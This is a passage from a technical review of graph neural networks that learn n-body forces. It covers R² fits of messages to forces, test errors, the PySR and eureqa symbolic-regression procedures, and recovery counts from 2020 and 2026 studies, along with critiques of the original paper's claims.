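where $\bar{e}$ is the component's average and the sums run over the recorded messages. An R² of 1 means that the component is exactly a linear function of the force, and 0 means that the force does not help to predict it linearly at all. The published values are:

| System | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
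| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charge, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charge, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.796 |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.332 |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
| Spring, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Spring, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.214 |

The bottleneck results are what the derivation predicts. All eight are at least 0.947, and six are above 0.99.

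The standard model's fit never exceeds 0.036. It has the same architecture and training data as the L1 model, so a penalty on the messages is enough to raise the fit from almost 0 to almost 1 for springs and the gravity-like forces. But for charges the L1 model fails, with an even lower fit than the standard model's.

The KL results fall in between. For springs and the gravity-like forces, they range from 0.77 to 0.88 in two dimensions but only from 0.21 to 0.33 in three. If the fits used randomly drawn messages rather than their means, noise would explain some of the shortfall, but it could hardly explain all of such a large drop.

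Cranmer and colleagues describe the penalties more favourably than this table supports. They say that the messages of all the constrained models are "highly correlated with the true forces", and that the L1 model has the highest correlations. But in the table, the L1 value is higher than the bottleneck value for only one system, springs in space. The two values are equal for three systems, and the bottleneck value is higher for the other four.

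The claim may be left over from an earlier draft. A reviewer of the paper by Cranmer and colleagues found the mean squared errors in that version of the table hard to interpret and suggested R² or a correlation instead. Mean squared error depends on the size of the messages, and the L1 penalty makes them small. A small message unrelated to the force can have a smaller squared error than a large message that follows the force closely.

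The failure of the L1 penalty on charges is the most puzzling result in the table, and Cranmer and colleagues do not discuss it. Test error does not explain the failure, since the L1 model's error for charges in three dimensions is 0.94, slightly below its error of 1.2 for the 1/r² force in two dimensions, where R² is 0.990.

One possible explanation is that the message leaves out the receiver's charge, $q_1$. The force between two charges is proportional to $q_1 q_2 / r^2$. The network could send a message proportional to $q_2 / r^2$, pointing along the line between the particles, and let the node update function multiply the summed messages by $q_1$. For each receiver, the message would then be an exact linear transformation of the force. But $q_1$ is −1 for half of the receivers and 1 for the rest, so the message and force would point the same way for one half and in opposite directions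 for the other. A single fit across all receivers would give an R² of about 0, while separate fits for positive and negative receivers would each give 1.

Cranmer and colleagues do not report separate fits. This explanation is less likely because the formula search also failed for these two networks, even though its inputs included both charges and it could easily have expressed such a message.

The table omits the damped springs and the discontinuous force. It also gives only one number per combination, with no error range, so readers cannot tell how much the results would change if the same network were retrained from different starting weights. This hardly matters for the gaps between 0.03 and 0.99, because they recur across systems, but the differences among the KL values could be partly chance.

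### Accuracy does not reveal the forces

Cranmer and colleagues tested each network on new simulations made with a different random seed. They used the same batch size, learning schedule and number of training epochs for every model. The mean absolute errors cover all twelve combinations of force and dimension:

| System | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charge, 2D | 49 | 50 | 52 | 60 |
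| Charge, 3D | 1.2 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 4.2 |
| Damped spring, 2D | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Damped spring, 3D | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 3.3 |
| Discontinuous, 2D | 0.064 | 0.074 | 0.044 | 1.8 |
| Discontinuous, 3D | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 4.2 |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.079 | 3.5 |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 3.5 |
| 1/r², 2D | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 9.3 |
| 1/r², 3D | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
| Spring, 2D | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 1.7 |
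| Spring, 3D | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.090 | 3.8 |

The standard, bottleneck and L1 models have similar errors. For each of the eight systems with linear fits, the highest error among the three is at most about a third above the lowest. Yet their R² values cover the whole range from 0 to 1. For springs in the plane, the standard and bottleneck models have errors of 0.047 and 0.046, but R² values of 0.032 and 1.000. For charges in space, the L1 model has both the lowest error and the lowest R² of all four models.

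A modeller who doesn't know the true forces therefore cannot use test accuracy to tell which of these networks computes forces in its messages, or whether the messages are worth interpreting.

A model with higher error can have messages that match the forces better. For springs in two dimensions, the KL model's error is about 36 times the standard model's, but its messages have an R² of 0.883. The KL model has the highest error on all twelve systems, and Tan and colleagues found the same on all four of theirs.

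A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that noise of size $\sigma$ in each of $D$ useful components causes an average prediction error of $c\sigma$, where $c$ depends on the force law and the units. Considering only the parts of the objective that depend on the noise, training minimises

$$c\sigma + D\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{2} - \log \sigma\right)$$

and the minimum is where $c\sigma = D(1 - \sigma^2)$. If the noise is well below 1, the error therefore settles near $D$, regardless of the force law: about 2 in the plane and 3 in space. The reported errors for the three spring-like systems are 1.5 to 1.8 in the plane and 3.3 to 4.2 in space, which is quite close for such a simple estimate. With a weight of 1, the KL model gives up accuracy because precise messages are too expensive. A smaller weight would allow lower errors, but Cranmer and colleagues report no results for other weights.

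The L1 model has the lowest error for eight of the twelve systems and ties with the standard model for the lowest on a ninth. The bottleneck model is less accurate than the L1 model for nine systems, although its messages have the right number of components. A reviewer asked whether this was just because the bottleneck model is smaller. In two dimensions, it has about a quarter fewer weights than the standard model, but it is more accurate than the standard model for six systems and less accurate for four, so size alone is not a convincing explanation.

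Cranmer and colleagues speculate about a link to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large networks train well because some small part happened to start with good weights. On this view, 100 components offer more chances of a good start than two, and the penalty later removes the rest. They also note that training time was limited, so the bottleneck model might catch up if trained longer.

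### What the fits leave out

The linear fits use the entire message for a bottleneck model, but only two or three of the 100 message components for the other models. These components are chosen because they vary most or have the largest KL divergence. The number chosen equals the dimension of the force, so the analyst has to know that dimension even for models that were not supposed to require it.

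In a standard network, a message component that varies a lot may not matter much. The message function could multiply a component by a thousand and the node update function could divide it by a thousand, with no effect on predictions. Ranking components by variance may therefore put an unimportant one first and an important one last. An L1 penalty raises the loss for large components, so the ones that still vary strongly after training are probably useful. Selecting components by variance is therefore more reliable for the L1 model than for the standard model, which could explain part of the difference between their R² values.

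Two high R² values also don't guarantee that the selected message components contain the whole force. If both follow the horizontal force, each can have an R² of 1 while the vertical force is in a third, unexamined message component. Tan and colleagues found something similar in a standard spring network, where both of the top message components contained only the vertical separation.

The fits also only predict messages from forces, not forces from messages. As in the earlier example with three message components, a component that mixes the force with an unrelated number $w$ gets a low R² even if subtracting another component would recover the force exactly. If the standard deviation of $w$ is ten times that of the force, R² is about 0.01, which is typical of the standard model.

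A fit in the opposite direction, from all 100 message components to each force component, would detect such a mixture. However, it could also fit well if the network never calculates the force, because the components are 100 different nonlinear functions of the particles' states, and a weighted sum of that many functions can approximate many others. Comparing the result with the same fit for an untrained network would show how much of the fit's accuracy comes from training.

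R² also depends mostly on extreme values, which are common under a 1/r² force. At the start of a simulation in the plane, only about one pair in 400 is closer than 0.1, but the force at such distances is so strong that these pairs account for about 98% of the variance in a force component. Unless the fits left out extreme values, the bottleneck model's R² of 0.993 mostly measures how well messages match forces in near-collisions, and the match could be much poorer for the other 399 in every 400 pairs without noticeably lowering R². The spring results do not have this problem, since a spring's force stays small at short range and grows with distance.

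## Fitting formulas to the message function

The linear fits compare messages with forces the analyst already knows. When the force is unknown, the analyst has only the particles' states and the messages the network computes from them, and must use symbolic regression to find a formula that links the two. The procedure changed little between 2019 and 2026.

### Preparing the data

In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues ran each trained network on random examples from its training data and recorded the inputs and outputs of the message function. They kept one message component per network, the one ranked first in the linear fits. The search therefore had 5,000 pairs of particles, each with one number to predict. A reviewer asked why they ignored the other components, and the published version gives no reason. But if messages are linear transformations of the force, one component is enough to find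 the form of the law, because every component depends on distance, mass and charge in the same way. Tan and colleagues fitted two components per network.

The search does not use the same inputs as the network. Cranmer and colleagues replaced the two particles' positions with the displacements $\Delta x = x_2 - x_1$ and $\Delta y = y_2 - y_1$ and the distance $r$. With these, the horizontal pull of gravity per unit of receiver mass is $m_2 \Delta x / r^3$. With raw positions it is

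$$\frac{m_2 (x_2 - x_1)}{\left[(x_2 - x_1)^2 + (y_2 - y_1)^2\right]^{3/2}}$$

and the search would have to discover Pythagoras' theorem on the way.

This replacement assumes that only relative positions matter. That is reasonable here because Cranmer and colleagues shifted all the particles by random amounts during training, which made absolute positions useless for prediction. They also left velocities out of the search, although the network receives them, so no formula could have included a drag term.

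Tan and colleagues added 0.01 to the distance, to match the potentials in the simulation code. The correction matters for close pairs. At a distance of 0.05, a plain $1/r^2$ is 400, but the simulated force is proportional to $1/0.06^2$, or about 278. Someone studying an unknown force would not know to make this correction.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program | *eureqa* | *eureqa*, and PySR for the success counts | PySR |
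| Inputs | displacements, $r$, $m_2$ | displacements, $r$, both masses, both charges | as in 2020, with 0.01 added to $r$ |
| Operators | +, −, ×, / | +, −, ×, /, >, <, power, exp, log, IF | +, −, ×, 1/x, exp, log |

The available operators limit which formulas the search can find. IF takes a condition and two values, and returns the first value if the condition holds and the second otherwise. The 2019 and 2026 searches lacked IF, so they could not directly express a force that switches on at a certain distance.

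The user also decides how much each symbol adds to a formula's complexity. In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues counted every operator, constant and variable, with powers, exponentials, logarithms and IF counting three times as much as other operators. For example, they list the formula $(4.59\, m_2 \Delta y - 15.5\, m_2 \Delta x)/r^2$ with a complexity of 16. Each of the two products in the numerator counts 5, for three quantities and two multiplication signs. The subtraction adds 1 and $r \times r$ adds 3, so the total without the division is 14. This figure and the others in the same lists fit only if a division counts as 2, which the paper does not mention.

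### The evolutionary search

Both *eureqa* and PySR use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a collection of formulas, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats this many times. *Eureqa* is a commercial program that grew out of work Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published in 2009. Its users cannot see or set most of the search settings, so Cranmer and colleagues switched to PySR, Miles Cranmer's own package, for their count of successes and failures. This let them use the same settings and the same number of search steps for every force law. They found that, given enough time, the two programs produced equivalent formulas at this level of complexity.

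PySR stores each formula as a tree. For $m_2 \Delta x / r$, the division is at the top, with the product $m_2 \times \Delta x$ on one branch and $r$ on the other. According to PySR's *API Reference*, a search by default has 31 separate populations of 27 formulas each. To choose a parent, the program draws 15 formulas from one population and takes the fittest with a probability of 0.982. It then changes a copy of that parent.

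The change is usually a mutation at one point of the tree. In $m_2 \Delta x / r$, a mutation might replace $m_2$ with $q_2$, turn the division into a multiplication, or expand $r$ into $r \times r$. Under the default settings, the most likely mutation is rotation, which regroups part of the tree, for example turning $(\Delta x + \Delta y) \times m_2$ into $\Delta x + (\Delta y \times m_2)$. In about 3% of steps, the program instead performs a crossover, where two formulas swap branches. If $m_2 \Delta x / r$ and $\Delta y / r^3$ swap denominators, the results are $m_2 \Delta x / r^3$, which is the formula for gravity, and $\Delta y / r$. Tan and colleagues explain that the program may accept or reject a mutated formula, with a probability that depends on the formula's fitness.

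Random changes are a poor way to find constants, so PySR also fits them numerically. For example, one of the 2020 formulas is $-142\, m_2 \Delta y / r^3$. With −1 in place of −142, it would have the same form but leave almost all of the message unexplained, and the search would probably discard it. Numerical fitting keeps the formula's form fixed, measures how the error changes with each constant, and adjusts all the constants to reduce the error. By default, a formula has a 14% chance of having its constants fitted in each iteration, and the fitting restarts twice from other values in case the first attempt ends in a poor local solution.

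PySR occasionally moves good formulas to other populations. It also tracks how common each level of complexity is and uses this to keep exploring both short and long formulas. Its output is a list of the most accurate formula found at each complexity during the search. Tan and colleagues allowed 7,000 iterations and a maximum complexity of 25. Their search on a message function took about ten minutes on a laptop processor.

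### Choosing one formula

Longer formulas in the list are always more accurate, so accuracy alone would select the longest. Cranmer and colleagues instead give each formula a score that compares it with the next simpler one in the list:

$$\text{score}_j = -\frac{\log(\text{error}_j / \text{error}_{j-1})}{c_j - c_{j-1}}$$

Here $c$ is the complexity and the logarithm is natural. In 2020 the error was the mean absolute difference between formula and message, while Cranmer and colleagues had used the mean squared difference in 2019. The logarithm makes the score depend on ratios of errors, so cutting the error from 100 to 50 counts as much as cutting it from 2 to 1. The method selects the formula with the highest score.

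For the 1/r force in the plane, the published list from a bottleneck model includes these formulas. The scores follow from the printed errors.

| Complexity | Formula for the message component | Error | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | $-34.8\, \Delta x / r^2$ | 31.17 | 0.39 |
| 10 | $-15.6\, m_2 \Delta x / r^2$ | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| 12 | $(\Delta y - 15.6\, m_2 \Delta x) / r^2$ | 6.96 | 0.07 |
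| 14 | $(10.7\, \Delta y - 15.5\, m_2 \Delta x) / r^2$ | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | $(4.59\, m_2 \Delta y - 15.5\, m_2 \Delta x) / r^2$ | 0.466 | 0.84 |
| 18 | $(4.55\, m_2 \Delta y - 15.5\, m_2 \Delta x) / r^2 - 0.238$ | 0.42 | 0.05 |

Between complexity 14 and 16, the error falls by a factor of 5.3. The logarithm of 5.3 is about 1.67, and dividing by the two added units gives 0.84, the highest score in the list. The only structural change in that step is an added factor of $m_2$ in the vertical term, which makes both directions depend on mass in the same way. The formulas at complexity 20 and 22 lower the error only to 0.38. The rule therefore selects the formula at complexity 16, which has exactly the form of a 1/r force.

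This formula is almost exactly ten times the one that Cranmer and colleagues published in 2019, with coefficients 0.46 and −1.55. Two separately trained networks are unlikely to learn the same direction by chance. The 2020 list probably comes from the 2019 network, with the messages multiplied by ten, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

The list for the 1/r² force is less clear-cut:

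| Complexity | Formula for the message component | Error | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | $-184\, \Delta y / r^2$ | 914 | 0.25 |
| 12 | $-142\, m_2 \Delta y / r^3$ | 160 | 0.44 |
| 14 | $(2.78 - 152\, m_2 \Delta y) / r^3$ | 131 | 0.10 |
| 16 | $(31.6\, \Delta x - 152\, m_2 \Delta y) / r^3$ | 69.4 | 0.32 |
| 18 | $(3.61 + 20.9\, \Delta x - 154\, m_2 \Delta y) / r^3$ | 42.3 | 0.25 |
| 20 | $(6.07 + 19.9\, m_2 \Delta x - 154\, m_2 \Delta y) / r^3$ | 18.4 | 0.42 |
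| 22 | $0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3\, m_2 \Delta x - 153\, m_2 \Delta y) / r^3$ | 18.0 | 0.01 |

Cranmer and colleagues shade one row in each list and state that it has the largest drop in error. For the 1/r² force, the printed errors give the largest drop at complexity 12, by a narrow margin, so that row should be the shaded one. Its formula contains only the vertical direction, and its error is almost nine times that of complexity 20.

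The rule drops the horizontal direction because this network happened to learn a nearly vertical message, with a horizontal coefficient about an eighth of the vertical one. In the 1/r list, the smaller coefficient is about 30% of the larger, and the rule keeps both. So the orientation of a message, which has no physical meaning, can affect which terms the rule keeps. This does little harm to the law, since in the short formula the pull is still proportional to the sender's mass and inversely proportional to the square of the distance.

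PySR's current default rule avoids this problem. It first discards every formula whose error is more than 1.5 times the lowest in the list, then picks the remaining formula with the highest score. For the 1/r² list, the error limit is about 27, which leaves only the formulas of complexity 20 and 22, and PySR would choose the one of complexity 20. For the 1/r list, it would still choose the formula of complexity 16.

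Even the formula at complexity 20 is not pure gravity, because it contains the term $6.07 / r^3$, which has no direction. For a sender of mass 1 that is 0.3 units to the side, this term is as large as the horizontal pull. Without this term, the formula has complexity 18, but the search kept a different formula at that complexity. Either the pure gravity law had an error above 42, or the search did not find it. In the first case, this network's messages would contain something besides the force when particles are very close.

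Tan and colleagues used the score from 2020. In their list for one message of a pruned 1/r² network, the error falls from 0.0513 at complexity 14 to 0.0260 at 16 and 0.0128 at 18, and then hardly changes. The scores at 16 and 18 are 0.34 and 0.35, so the longer formula wins by very little:

$$\phi^e_2 = \frac{m_2(\Delta x + 0.59\, \Delta y)}{r^3} + 0.08$$

The formula as printed has a complexity of 16, not 18. The printed version seems to omit by mistake a constant factor of about 0.01 that the neighbouring formulas include.

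The score does not guarantee that the selected formula is the true law. Cranmer and colleagues chose it because it recovered the right formula most often in tests where they knew the answer. When the force is unknown, it is worth reading the whole list of formulas, since the selected formula alone does not show whether the result was close, as it was for the 1/r² force.

### Reading a formula as a force law

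The derivation says that a message component is a weighted sum of force components, plus a possible constant. A fitted formula should therefore have the form

$$\phi^e_1 \approx (a_x \Delta x + a_y \Delta y)\, g + b$$

where $g$ depends on distance, masses and charges. The numbers $a_x$ and $a_y$ define a direction that the network chose arbitrarily, and $b$ is an offset that the node update function can remove. Only $g$ contains physics. The force points along the line between the particles, and its strength is proportional to $g$ times $r$, because the length of the displacement is itself $r$.

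For springs in the plane, Cranmer and colleagues recovered this formula from an L1 model:

$$\phi^e_1 \approx 0.60\, \Delta x + 1.36\, \Delta y - \frac{1.37\, \Delta y + 0.60\, \Delta x}{r} - 0.0025$$

The displacements appear twice, in nearly the same proportion, so the formula is approximately $(0.60\, \Delta x + 1.36\, \Delta y)(1 - 1/r)$ with a negligible offset. Here $g$ is $1 - 1/r$, and multiplying by $r$ gives a force proportional to $r - 1$, as for a spring with a rest length of 1.

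A numerical check confirms this. If the sender is three units to the right and four units up, the distance is 5 and the formula gives 5.78. The simulated spring pulls with a force of 2 × (5 − 1) = 8, whose components are 4.8 and 6.4. The dot product of this force with half of the formula's direction, (0.30, 0.68), is 0.30 × 4.8 + 0.68 × 6.4 = 5.79. The search found both the rest length and how the force grows with distance without being given either.

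Cranmer and colleagues write the expected spring formula as $(\mathbf{a} \cdot (\Delta x, \Delta y))(r - 1) + b$. Taken literally, this gives a force proportional to $r(r - 1)$, which is wrong for a spring. The recovered formula is correct, whereas the expected one holds only if $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the components of a unit vector.

The formula for the discontinuous force, also from an L1 model in the plane, is

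$$\phi^e_1 \approx \text{IF}(r > 2,\ \ 0.15\, r \Delta y + 0.19\, r \Delta x,\ \ 0) - 0.038$$

The direction is (0.19, 0.15), and $g$ is zero below a distance of 2 and $r$ beyond it, so the force beyond that distance is proportional to $r^2$. The search also found the threshold of 2. Because of the offset, particles closer than 2 still send a message of −0.038 although they exert no force. A particle with three partners receives a total offset of −0.114, which the node update function has to cancel.

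The formula that Cranmer and colleagues present for the 1/r² force in three dimensions, $(0.021\, m_2 \Delta x - 0.077\, m_2 \Delta y)/r^3$, has no $\Delta z$ term. A reviewer objected that the expected formula has one. The network's direction may happen to have almost no $z$ component, or the selection rule may have cut a weaker term, as it does in the 1/r² list for the plane. The paper gives no list for the three-dimensional case, so it is unclear which explanation is right. Either way, the formula depends correctly on mass and distance.

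### Why the search needs the network

Cranmer and colleagues illustrate the benefit of the network with a made-up problem. To compute a number $z$ from 100 vectors of five numbers each, one applies a function $g$ to every vector, adds up the results, and applies a second function $f$ to the sum. A direct search for a formula for $z$ has 500 input variables. A network with the same structure learns $g$ and $f$ separately, so the search for $g$ has only five input variables and the search for $f$ has only one.

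With a billion candidates for each function and a million formulas tested per second, a joint search would take about 32,000 years and the two separate searches 33 minutes in total. A genetic algorithm does not test every candidate, so the real difference may be smaller. But in a joint search, a correct $g$ does not improve the fit much until $f$ is roughly right, so the program may discard it. The trained network provides a separate target for each function, so a good $g$ scores well as soon as the search finds it.

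The direct *eureqa* search that Cranmer and colleagues ran on raw six-body data ended in this formula for the horizontal acceleration of particle 2:

$$\ddot{x}_2 = \frac{288{,}000\, x_1}{446\, y_4^2 + 2080\, y_4} - 109\, x_1 + \frac{0.426}{367\, y_4 - 1470} - 0.0000598\, x_6$$

The indices are particle numbers. The formula fits the data poorly, and its first term becomes infinite whenever particle 4 crosses the horizontal axis, wherever particle 2 is.

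The correct formula has five terms, one for each of the other bodies, and each contains a distance written out in coordinates. In the plane, its complexity is about 130 by the 2020 count, compared with 16 to 20 for the message formulas above. Part of this gap comes from the inputs to the raw search rather than from the network. If that search had also received displacements and distances, the correct formula's complexity would have been about 54. The search would still be very hard, and Cranmer and colleagues do not report trying it.

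With only two bodies, the network would offer no such advantage, because each body's acceleration would already come from a single partner. An analyst could also skip the network by restricting the search to formulas that express the acceleration as a sum of one unknown function over all partners. PySR now accepts templates for the form of an expression, which could make this possible. Neither the 2020 nor the 2026 study tests such a search, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the trained network and how much from the assumption that pairwise influences add up.

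A reviewer also asked for a comparison with earlier methods, particularly one that uses neural networks to break a formula search into smaller problems. The published paper includes no such comparison and says only that AI Feynman, a program of this kind, cannot fit the constants these tasks require.

In principle, the method yields formulas for both the message function and the node update function, which together replace the whole network. But the n-body equations that Cranmer and colleagues published from these networks in 2019 and 2020 describe only the messages, as do those from Tan and colleagues. None of these equations predicts an acceleration by itself, because the trained node update function has to undo the arbitrary direction, remove the offset and, for springs and charges, divide by the receiver's mass. Cranmer and colleagues fitted and combined both formulas only in their work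 on dark-matter halos.

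## How often the force law is recovered

Cranmer and colleagues in 2020 and Tan and colleagues in 2026 counted how often symbolic regression recovered the correct force law. Both groups simulated known forces, so they could check each fitted formula against the right answer.

### The 2020 count

Cranmer and colleagues tested each model on eight systems: charges, springs, the 1/r force and the 1/r² force, each in two and three dimensions. For each model and system, they fitted a formula to one message component and marked the result as a success or a failure. The table shows the number of successes out of two for each force law.

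| Force law | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charge | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/r | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/r² | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 8 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Every cell is 0 or 2 because in each case the model either succeeded in both two and three dimensions or failed in both. The count leaves out the damped springs and the discontinuous force, although the latter gave one of the best formulas in the paper.

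For the standard, bottleneck and L1 models, the search succeeded wherever the linear fit to the true forces was nearly perfect and failed wherever the fit explained almost none of the variance. For the KL model, however, the search succeeded for springs in three dimensions, where the linear fit explained 21% of the variance, and failed for the 1/r² force in two dimensions, where it explained 77%.

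Cranmer and colleagues do not define success, and readers cannot check the marks in their table, because the marks come from searches with PySR and all the printed formulas come from *eureqa*. The appendix lists the KL model's formula for springs in three dimensions as a failed reconstruction, but the table marks the same case as a success. The change of program may explain this disagreement, if one of the searches stopped too early.

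### Two formulas that failed

The disputed spring formula is

$$\phi^e_1 \approx 0.57\, \Delta y + 0.32\, \Delta z$$

The fitted formula describes a spring with no rest length, which pulls at every distance. The correct formula has an extra factor of $1 - 1/r$, which is 0.8 at a distance of 5 and 0.5 at a distance of 2. Below a distance of 1 the factor is negative, because a compressed spring pushes. The missing $\Delta x$ need not be an error, since the direction of a message is arbitrary.

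Such a formula can still fit fairly well. Only about 8% of pairs in three dimensions start less than 1 apart, so its sign is rarely wrong. The extra factor would also add seven units of complexity by the 2020 count, which the selection rule allows only if the error falls enough. If the recorded messages included the KL model's random noise, no formula could have reduced the error very much.

The other example is from a standard model under the 1/r force in three dimensions:

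$$\phi^e_1 \approx \begin{cases} (0.041 + 0.021\, m_2)/r & \text{if } \Delta z > 0 \\ (0.041 + 0.067\, m_2)/r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a sender of mass 1 at a distance of 1, the message is 0.062 if the sender is above the receiver and 0.108 if it is below. The formula is the sum of two parts. The first, $\pm 0.023\, m_2 / r$, with a minus sign for senders above, is a crude version of the vertical force. It depends on mass and distance in the right way, but it is the same for a sender almost level with the receiver as for one directly overhead. The second part, $(0.041 + 0.044\, m_2)/r$, does not depend on direction, and for a sender of mass 1 it is almost four times as large as the first. The node update function could not subtract it as a constant offset, because it differs from sender to sender.

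### The 2026 repeat

Tan and colleagues trained new networks on four two-dimensional, four-body systems. Their description of the setup lists a gravitational force where their results have charges, which is probably a slip. Each system had 700,000 samples for training, 150,000 for validation and 150,000 for testing.

Both learned functions had three hidden layers of 300 units, one layer more than the 2020 paper describes. Training ran for 100 epochs in batches of 64, or about 1.1 million updates. Random noise with a standard deviation of 3 was added to the positions of all particles "simultaneously". This must mean one common shift per snapshot, because separate noise of that size for each particle would have obscured the distances on which the forces depend.

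The comparison covers five strategies: the four from 2020 and pruning. Formulas were fitted to two message components from each of 20 networks, giving 40 formulas. In the bottleneck and pruning models, these were the only two active components. In the other models, they were the two that ranked highest in importance, or in KL divergence for the KL model. The table shows how many of each network's two formulas had the correct form, with the network's mean absolute test error in brackets.

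| System | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL | Pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charge | 0 (18.20) | 2 (19.12) | 1 (18.06) | 0 (39.80) | 2 (19.40) |
| 1/r | 1 (0.26) | 2 (0.25) | 2 (0.32) | 0 (15.40) | 2 (0.28) |
| 1/r² | 1 (24.07) | 2 (25.25) | 1 (21.67) | 2 (57.80) | 2 (23.77) |
| Spring | 2 (0.24) | 2 (0.16) | 2 (0.20) | 2 (7.29) | 2 (0.23) |
| Total out of 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

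As in the 2020 results, low test error does not predict that the symbolic search will succeed. The L1 model has the lowest error for charges and for the 1/r² force, but these are the two systems where the search failed on one of the model's message components. Under the 1/r² force, the KL model has more than twice the error of any other model, yet the search found the correct form for both of its components.

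The KL model may have failed on the 1/r force simply because its messages contained little for the search to find. Its error there is 15.40, while the variance that Tan and colleagues report for scale corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9.4, so a network that always predicted the average acceleration might have done no worse.

### Partial successes

A formula from the bottleneck spring model shows what a clean success looks like:

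$$\phi^e_1 = \left(\frac{1}{r} - 0.9995\right)(1.86\, \Delta x + 0.89\, \Delta y) + 0.032$$

Apart from the offset, the message is zero at a distance of 1.0005, almost exactly the rest length.

Of the 30 successes, 14 have a footnote, and some of the footnotes matter more than others. In six cases, one message contains only $\Delta x$ and the other only $\Delta y$, but together they contain the whole force. This happens for the bottleneck model on charges and for all four of the KL model's successes.

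In the standard spring model, by contrast, both message components contain only $\Delta y$. The network accurately predicts accelerations in both directions, so the horizontal force must reach the node update function through some of the other 98 components.

Five more successes have only one direction in at least one of the two messages. For the L1 spring model and the pruned charge model, the other message supplies the missing direction. For the standard model under the 1/r² force and the L1 model on charges, the other message failed, so the analyst recovers only half of the force. The fifth is the L1 model under the 1/r² force, where the footnote does not match the formula that Tan and colleagues print:

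$$\phi^e_1 = \frac{m_2(\Delta x + \Delta y + 0.435)}{r^3}$$

This expression has both directions and an unwanted constant, so the remaining footnote, "correct form, but with a small constant added to a term", would fit it. The paper uses that footnote only for the pruned model under the 1/r force.

The constant in this formula is significant for close pairs, where the force is strongest. If $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are both 0.2, the bracket should be 0.4 but is 0.835. If both are −0.2, it should be −0.4 but is 0.035, so the pull almost disappears. The resulting error depends on each sender's mass and distance, so the node update function cannot remove it by subtracting a fixed number.

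A constant can also be partly right. For one message of the pruned charge model, the search found

$$\phi^e_2 = \frac{q_1 q_2 (\Delta x - 0.033)}{(r + 0.036)\, r^2} + 0.086$$

If $r$ includes the 0.01 that the simulation adds to every distance, the exact force has $(r - 0.01)\, r^2$ in the denominator. The exact force therefore does have a constant in that place, but with the opposite sign and a smaller magnitude.

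A stricter count would accept only formulas without a footnote and the pairs that split the two directions between them. The bottleneck model would keep all eight of its successes and the KL model its four. Pruning would fall to six, L1 to three and the standard model to one. Among the constrained models, L1 would lose the largest share of its successes, although some of its missing directions may be weak terms that the selection rule cut.

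### The two counts side by side

The totals for the bottleneck, L1 and KL models are coincidentally 8, 6 and 4 in both years. The 2020 count covers one component from each of eight networks per model, half of them for three-dimensional systems, while the 2026 count covers two components from each of four networks per model. Two components of the same network are not independent trials, because a network that has learned the force properly is likely to have it in both.

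A closer comparison uses only the two-dimensional systems and only the first component from 2026, assuming the components are numbered by rank. Each cell gives the 2020 result, then the 2026 result.

| System in the plane | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charge | no, no | yes, yes | no, no | no, no |
| 1/r | no, no | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, no |
| 1/r² | no, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes | no, yes |
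| Spring | no, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |

The bottleneck and L1 results are the same in both years for every system, so the L1 model's trouble with charges is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The search can handle charges, since it succeeded with every bottleneck model, but they are harder than gravity. Charges are −1 or 1 at random, so a formula that omits one or both charges fits hardly better than a constant. Under gravity, a formula without the sender's mass already removes part of the error, which gives the search a partial solution to improve. The L1 model's second component on charges did succeed in 2026, so the penalty does not always prevent a network from sending this force.

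The KL model succeeded on two of the four systems in both studies, but it recovered the 1/r force in only one study and the 1/r² force only in the other. The 2020 results for these forces were the same in two and three dimensions, which would be surprising if they were due to chance alone. A difference between the studies, such as the depth of the networks or the exact scaling of the penalty, may decide the outcome, but neither paper tests this.

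The standard model changed the most, from no successes to two. For springs, it gave a better formula in 2026 than in 2020 despite a higher test error (0.24, compared with 0.047), so better training does not obviously explain the change. The formulas in both new successes also have only one direction, and Cranmer and colleagues do not say whether they would have accepted such formulas. Even so, an unconstrained network can evidently send something close to a force.

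Neither study reports how the results vary with the network's random initial weights. Counting networks instead of components, the bottleneck model succeeded in all 12 cases across the two studies. If these were independent trials with the same chance of success, the failure rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. For pruning, which succeeded on all four networks, it could be as high as 53%. The two studies are not fully independent, since Miles Cranmer is an author of both and the 2026 data come from the 2020 simulation code.

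Cranmer and colleagues argue that a strong constraint makes the search more likely to succeed, but they make no general claim about when it will succeed. The results from both years support their argument.

### Does pruning find the dimension?

Pruning matched the bottleneck on the main count of recovered force laws, but the user has to set the number of components. Tan and colleagues claim that pruning works out how many a force needs, which would make the result important. Their own description implies otherwise, because training removes components until their number matches the dimension of the system, which someone has to know beforehand.

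In SymTorch's source code, the argument `target_dim` sets the final number of active components. It has no default value, so pruning will not run without it. The code calculates this number for every step before training begins, so neither the prediction error nor the messages can change it.

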